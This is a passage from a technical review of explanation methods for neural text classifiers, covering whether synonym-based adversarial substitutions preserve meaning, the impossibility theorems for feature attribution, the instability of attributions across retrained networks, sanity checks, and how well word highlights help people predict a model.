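Human ratings also suggest that synonym-based attacks often change a text's meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) showed people short passages before and after a substitution. For TextFooler, the most convincing of the four attacks studied, only 24% of substitutions received an average rating that leaned clearly towards the meaning being preserved. Because most attacks change several words, the researchers estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. If each replacement independently has a 24% chance of being acceptable, two replacements are both acceptable only about 6% of the time.

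Later work relies more on language models to check meaning. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) uses a model that tests whether one text follows from another, on the grounds that similarity scores are insufficient. *perturber* (2026) describes a service designed to rewrite texts without changing their meaning. A language model classified all of the formatting changes as preserving meaning, but only 74% of the word-level edits. For topic classification, the check can be simpler. People who don't know how a title was altered could assign it to a topic, and the attack would succeed only if the LSTM chose a different topic.

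### Random substitutes at the same distance

The missing control is a set of random substitutes just as far from the original word in GloVe as the adversarial ones. Suppose an adversarial pair replaces a word with one at a $d_S$ of 0.14. The control would replace the same word, in the same title, with a random word at about 0.14. Both substitutes should be the same part of speech, and both methods should get the same number of tries. If the adversarial pairs still changed more decisions, TME would have contributed something beyond GloVe distance.

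One could add substitutes that are at the same GloVe distance but close to the original word in TME, which should change the fewest decisions. If they changed as many as the random words, the automaton would not show which words the LSTM treats as alike. Random changes are a common comparison in this field. For example, *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) reports accuracy on randomly altered texts alongside accuracy under attack.

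Until someone runs this comparison, each published pair is best treated as a hypothesis about the LSTM. The way to check one is to collect real titles that contain either word, swap the words in both directions and average the change in the class probabilities. For two words $a$ and $b$ and a set $X$ of titles with a gap where the word goes, the average is

$$\Delta(a, b) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c \big| P_c(x_a) - P_c(x_b) \big|$$

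where $x_a$ is the title with $a$ in the gap. The result is 0 if the swap never matters and 1 if it always moves all the probability to other classes. A collaborative pair should score lower than random pairs of words, and an adversarial pair should score higher than other pairs at the same GloVe distance. Because the test measures the prediction at the end of the title, it would also reveal that "not" and "the" are not interchangeable.

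This measure could replace TME for finding pairs. Putting every word in the news vocabulary into the same 100 titles would require about 2 million runs of the LSTM, roughly 100 times the number of training titles. One could then compare any two words by the LSTM's outputs. Rare words would have as many observations as common ones, and there would be no missing rows to fill. But many of the titles would be nonsense, and the LSTM's outputs for nonsense may differ from its outputs for real news.

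## What can word attributions not establish?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences from attribution scores do not follow for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and Shapley values. A high positive score for "good" does not mean that a stronger word would raise the class score further, and a score of zero does not mean that the word could be anything. Swapping one word for another in real titles shows directly how a network responds to that change.

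### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

The theorem concerns methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores $a_j$ add up to the difference between the output on the input $x$ and the average output on the baseline inputs $x'$, of which there may be only one:

$$\sum_j a_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}[f(x')]$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of input $j$ depends only on $f_j$. For such a model, the two properties together leave just one possible score:

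$$a_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}[f_j(x'_j)]$$

This formula uses the value of $f_j$ at the input and at the baseline, but nothing about how $f_j$ behaves near the input. Take two models,

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_A(x_1, x_2) &= \max(0,\; 2x_1 - 1) + x_2 \\
f_B(x_1, x_2) &= \min(4x_1,\; 3 - 2x_1) + x_2
\end{aligned}
$$

with the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The table shows the part of each model that depends on $x_1$.

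| | $f_A$ | $f_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the baseline, $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Value at the input, $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Value at $x_1 = 1.1$ | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Every complete and linear method gives $x_1$ a score of 1 in both models, yet a small increase in $x_1$ raises $f_A$ and lowers $f_B$. A score of 0 also does not show that small changes in $x_1$ have no effect. If the first part of the model were $\min(2x_1, 2 - 2x_1)$, it would be 0 at both the baseline and the input, so $x_1$ would score 0 even though the slope at the input is −2.

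Now suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls as $x_1$ grows. The specificity of their rule is the lowest probability with which it answers "rises" for any model that does rise. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it answers "falls" for any model that falls. Since $f_A$ and $f_B$ have identical scores, the rule must answer "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is then right about $f_B$ with probability $p$ and about $f_A$ with probability $1 - p$, so

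$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem extends the argument to distinguishing any two local behaviours. The proof keeps the chosen behaviour near the input and adjusts the slope farther away until the average over the baseline gives the desired score.

The limit concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, so a rule could still work for most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analyzed an average case. For curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, and for a suitable range of baselines, the sign of the score differs from that of the slope at $x = 1$ more than a quarter of the time.

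### How far does the theorem reach?

The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. An LSTM does not meet it exactly, because its sigmoid and tanh functions can only approximate straight pieces, but smooth curves can also have equal scores and opposite slopes.

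Integrated gradients is linear because, in a sum of separate functions, each partial derivative involves only one of them. Interventional Shapley values are linear because adding an input to such a sum changes the output by the same amount whatever other inputs are present. Conditional Shapley values, however, gave "Hong" a score of 0.25 in the "Hong Kong" example although the model ignored that word. A complete and linear method would have to give it zero. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for the conditional form but leave the proof to future work.

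Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a separate check because its scores usually do not add up to the class score. The scores also depend on the network's weights, not only on the function it computes, as Hao showed with two LSTMs. Contextual decomposition is also incomplete, because a word's score leaves out its interactions with other words.

A method that the theorem does not cover can still be unreliable. Occlusion is not complete in general, but it also gives $x_1$ a score of 1 in both $f_A$ and $f_B$. Before using LRP to predict the effect of a change, one would have to build such pairs as networks and check whether its scores differ between the two networks in each pair.

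The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously, as the entries of an embedding do. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which a vocabulary has. Suppose a position in a review contributes 0 to the score when it is blank and 1 when it contains "good", but "great" would contribute 2 in one network and 0.5 in another. Measured against a blank, "good" gets an attribution of 1 in both networks, so the attribution does not show whether "great" would have contributed more. But if the only question is how blanking the position changes the score, occlusion measures that exactly.

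### Running the network on the changed text

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. To test whether the output is sensitive to an input, one samples values near the current one and checks whether the output changes. If the change is visible in a fraction $r$ of the neighbourhood, $n$ random samples all miss it with probability $(1-r)^n$. With $r = 0.2$, ten samples miss it about 11% of the time. A known limit on how fast the output can change keeps $r$ from being tiny.

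The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the relevant changes without false alarms. Single words are easier to test because they have a finite list of replacements. Trying 20 adjectives in place of "good" takes 20 runs and answers the question for those adjectives in that text.

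The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by running each network on 20 values near the original. Shapley scores and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, where the networks may have been nearly linear, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The experiments tested small changes and did not include text. Many users of word attributions want to know what would happen without the word, which is closer to what attributions with a zero baseline measure.

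### Equally good networks, different rankings

Training the same network twice from different starting weights can produce two equally accurate networks that rely on different words. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that this limits any global ranking of features. They consider three properties. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ more importance. It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class, and complete if it decides every pair. "Complete" here does not mean that the scores add up to the output.

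The theorem needs only one condition, which the researchers call the Rashomon property. It holds when, for two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model in the class gives more importance to $j$ and another gives more to $k$. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it keeps this order for the model that gives more importance to $k$, so it is not faithful to that model. The researchers checked this argument with the proof assistant Lean.

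The condition is likely to hold when two features are correlated, because a model can get much the same information from either. If the features are interchangeable and the training method doesn't favour either, two training runs rank them in opposite orders half the time. Caraker and colleagues measured a rate of 48% on a breast cancer dataset and found some instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. The condition fails if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training method favours one feature by design.

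Near-synonyms are not always correlated. A reviewer who writes "dull" may not need "tedious", so the two may rarely appear together in short texts. Words from fixed expressions, such as "Hong" and "Kong", fit the theorem better. Two synonyms can still swap ranks between training runs, since one network may learn a stronger response to "dull" and another to "tedious". Retraining the classifier several times would show whether this happens.

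Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance over many models so that interchangeable features tie. They report that the share of reversed pairs drops below 1% with at least 25 models. Like discarding words that don't reappear after retraining, averaging suits the study of a task better than the study of one network. If that network really relies more on "dull" than on "tedious", the average would hide it.

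Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured how much explanations of single texts vary. They fine-tuned four transformers on four text datasets, twice each, with different starting weights in the layers above the pretrained part. For texts that both versions classified alike, they measured the overlap of the top quarter of words, again as shared words divided by distinct words. They also compared each trained network with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. These are averages over the 16 combinations:

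| Method | Two trained networks | Trained network and randomised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gradient norm, averaged over noisy copies of the text | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Shapley estimate | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Lists with an overlap of 0.65 share almost four fifths of their words. Zafar and colleagues consider this too low for networks that make nearly the same predictions, and suspect that redundant words are one cause. But two networks can agree on nearly every label and still use different evidence, and then their explanations should differ. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) tried to reduce the variation by training for robustness. The overlap between four networks rose from 0.33–0.44 to 0.41–0.56.

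### Explanations of random weights

The last column of the table is harder to defend. When words are ranked by gradient norm, the top words for a trained network overlap as much with those for its randomised copy as with those for another trained network. This is partly because Zafar and colleagues randomised only the upper layers, which left most of the copy's weights unchanged.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this kind of test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new explanation with the original. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its explanations with those of a normally trained network. An explanation that hardly changes in these tests can't show what the network has learned.

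Gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly responded to random weights. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the ranking by absolute size stayed similar, and the bird in a photograph was still recognizable. Both methods multiply by the input, so bright and dark areas remain visible whatever the weights are. On text, a word with a large embedding could get a large score for the same reason. Taking absolute values, as many word highlights do, would discard the sign, which is the part of the score that depends most on training.

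*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP also preserved the outline of a bird after several blocks of an image network were randomised. A variant that compares classes removed much of the outline. These studies include no comparable result for LRP on LSTMs. The test would be easy to run by randomising the output layer, then the recurrent weights, and checking whether the signed word scores change.

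The outcome of the test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave different results for a random network. If an image contains a single object, any method that highlights edges will mark that object. Passing the test is weak evidence by itself, since a method that returned new random scores each time would pass.

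Zafar and colleagues also report that, even for the randomised networks, removing the words that a method ranked highest changed the prediction sooner than removing random words. They treat this as a warning about removal tests, but a network with random upper layers still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words. The result does show that success in a removal test is not evidence that a network has learned anything sensible.

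### What happens when the unimportant words go?

If low-scoring words don't matter to a prediction, deleting them should preserve the evidence for it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure called input reduction. It scores every word by gradient × input for the predicted answer, deletes the lowest-scoring word, and repeats these steps as long as the prediction stays the same. The researchers also explored several deletion orders at once to find the shortest reduced input.

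They applied it to three networks built on LSTMs. One answers questions about a paragraph, one decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, and one answers questions about images. On average, only 2.3 words of the questions about paragraphs, 1.5 words of the second sentences and 2.3 words of the questions about images remained. For example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

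Feng and colleagues then gave people the full and reduced versions. They had constructed the reduced versions so that the networks' answers stayed the same. The last column comes from networks that the researchers fine-tuned to be uncertain about reduced inputs.

| Human accuracy (%) | Full input | Reduced input | Reduced input after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
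| Second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| Second sentence is neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| Second sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

When people chose between a reduced input and a random selection of the same number of words, they split almost evenly. A different architecture given 150 of the reduced second sentences made the same prediction 81% of the time, so the reduced words were not specific to one network. The researchers report similar reductions for sentiment analysis.

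In one example, the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" refers to a paragraph about two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score, so it was removed first. Without it, a person could not tell which team the question was about, but the network kept its answer and its high confidence. Feng and colleagues blame the network for this failure rather than the attribution, because the network did not depend on "Broncos" and had never learned to be less certain about incomplete questions.

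Low scores do not show which words can be deleted together. Scores also change as words are deleted. In another question, "advertisement" was the most important word after one deletion and the least important after the next. A set of scores therefore describes the text it was computed for, and may not hold once a single word is removed.

Fine-tuning raised the average length of the reduced questions about paragraphs from 2.3 to 5.0 words without lowering accuracy on complete questions. People also answered the reduced questions more accurately, and some of that improvement must come from having more words to read. But they also came to prefer the reduced questions to random selections of the same number of words, by 63% to 37%, so the remaining words had become more meaningful.

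### Retraining without the top words

A drawback of removal tests is that the network was not trained on texts with gaps. One solution is to delete the supposedly important words from the whole dataset and train a new network on what is left. If the words mattered, the new network should be less accurate than one trained with the same number of randomly chosen words deleted. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted this test from image classification.

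The original version can fail when words are redundant. If a review contains "great" and "I really liked it", the retrained network still has enough evidence to classify the review when "great" is hidden. Madsen and colleagues therefore hide only the top 10% of words, retrain, recompute the scores with the new network, hide another 10%, and so on. A good method should give "liked" a high score once "great" is hidden.

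They plotted accuracy against the share of hidden words and measured the area between the curve for random words and the curve for each method. As a percentage of the largest possible area, a perfect method would score 100 and random choice 0. These are results for a bidirectional LSTM with attention:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
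| Long film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Short film reviews | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anemia records | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Inference between sentences | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |

Integrated gradients did best on both sets of film reviews and worst on the diabetes records and the inference task. The results also depended on the network. With the transformer RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 56.7 on the inference task, and the gradient norm scored 25.4 on long film reviews. Attention was among the better measures on most datasets, a more favourable result than much of the earlier debate would suggest. Madsen and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend any one method in general. They did not test LRP, occlusion or contextual decomposition.

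The procedure can also make a method look worse than it is. The scores are computed for the correct label, so the procedure removes "bad" mainly from negative reviews. A review that still contains "bad" is then more likely to be positive, and the retrained network can learn this. Such leaks of label information might explain some of the negative values in the table, because they can raise accuracy above that of random deletion.

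Retraining has a more basic drawback for studying a particular classifier. Every point on the curve comes from a new network, so the result describes an architecture and a dataset, not the network that made a given decision. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by including masked words in the original fine-tuning. The network has then been trained on texts with hidden words, so one can repeat the deletion steps on it without retraining. But an LSTM trained only on complete reviews would first need this training, which would change the network one wanted to explain.

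### What if the methods disagree?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared most about the top features, their order and their signs, and paid little attention to the exact values.

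The researchers then applied six methods to an LSTM that sorted news into four topics: LIME, a Shapley estimate, gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies, gradient × input and integrated gradients. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Of the pairs they highlight, gradients and gradient × input agreed most, sharing 61% of their top words. Most pairs of methods had the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top words.

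That last figure exaggerates the disagreement. If two lists matched except for an extra word at the top of one, no word would be in the same position, although the lists would share ten of their 11 words. Two random lists from a 44-word text would share about a quarter of their words, so 61% is well above chance. Some disagreement is also legitimate, since gradients and gradient × input measure different things.

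In practice, it is hard to choose between conflicting explanations. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 86% of the responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This may give users fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement does not establish faithfulness, since methods can share the same weakness. Gradients and single deletions, for example, both overlook redundant words. Checking against a known answer or changing the text directly is a better way to settle a conflict than counting how many methods agree.

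### Do word scores help people predict a network?

Even a faithful explanation may be of little use to its reader. One measure of usefulness is simulatability, or how accurately people can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, people see a text and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of the text. Comparing how accurately people predict with and without an explanation shows whether it helped.

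Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with five explanation methods on text and tabular data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the outputs of a tabular classifier, and explanations based on similar examples helped in counterfactual tests, but there was no clear evidence that LIME's word scores helped on text. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped, so asking users whether they like highlighted words is a poor substitute for testing whether those words help.

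*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) extends these tests to language models. It uses a two-phase design, with both people and language models as judges, to test whether a model's own verbal explanations improve predictions of its behaviour. Language models are cheaper than human participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanations. A judge that can guess the classifier's answer from the review alone will do well whatever the explanation contains, so the test needs a control without the explanation.

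Users may also want information that word scores do not provide. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants saw explanations from a system that detects fake reviews, and the vast majority judged word highlighting negatively. One asked for a short note beside each highlight explaining why the words were relevant. A few valued highlights as a quick overview. Hase and Bansal's results are a reason not to treat these opinions as a measure of how useful the explanations are.

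### What defenders of attribution reply

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that we must specify the question before we try to explain a model, not that explanation is impossible. Attributions can reliably answer some narrow questions. A gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change to an embedding, and occlusion shows the effect of setting one embedding to zero. Attributions can also reduce the number of words to test directly. Trying 20 replacements for every word of a 179-word review would take 3,580 runs of the network, but trying them for only the five highest-scoring words takes 100. The top five may leave out an important word, which is most likely when the text is redundant.

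Researchers can also check a method on cases where they know the answer, for example by planting words in the texts. Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid alternative to their own test, but caution that a network may behave quite differently on texts with a planted cue. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) does a similar check with language models that receive a passage along with a question. It compares cases where the answer came from the passage with cases where it came from what the model had already learned, and checks whether the passage ranks higher in the former. Success would support using the method to tell where an answer came from, but not to predict how a different passage would affect the answer.

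Scoring larger units solves some of the problems with single words. Phrase scores can show the joint effect of "not" and "good", and sentence scores may vary less between networks. *More Than Words* (2021) compared two networks that differed only in their starting weights. In one comparison, both networks had the same top quarter of sentences for 53% of texts. Sentence scores were more stable than word scores in most comparisons, though not on every dataset or with every method. Part of this stability arises because a text has fewer sentences than words. Two random choices of one sentence out of four agree a quarter of the time, while two random choices of 20 words out of 80 are almost never identical.

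Choosing a different unit does not help when the evidence is something missing from the text. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish texts containing the name "John" from texts in which a random word replaced it. The task is perfectly learnable, but LRP has no "John" to highlight in the second class. Its average scores for that class were flatter, with small peaks at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that the network relied on several unimportant words.

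Substitution can reveal this kind of evidence. Putting "John" into a text from the second class changes the prediction, while putting in other names does not. However, someone has to think of trying "John", and the result holds only for the texts and words they tried. Substitution is still often the best way to check a claim about a specific word, because it measures how the network responds to the change the claim is about.
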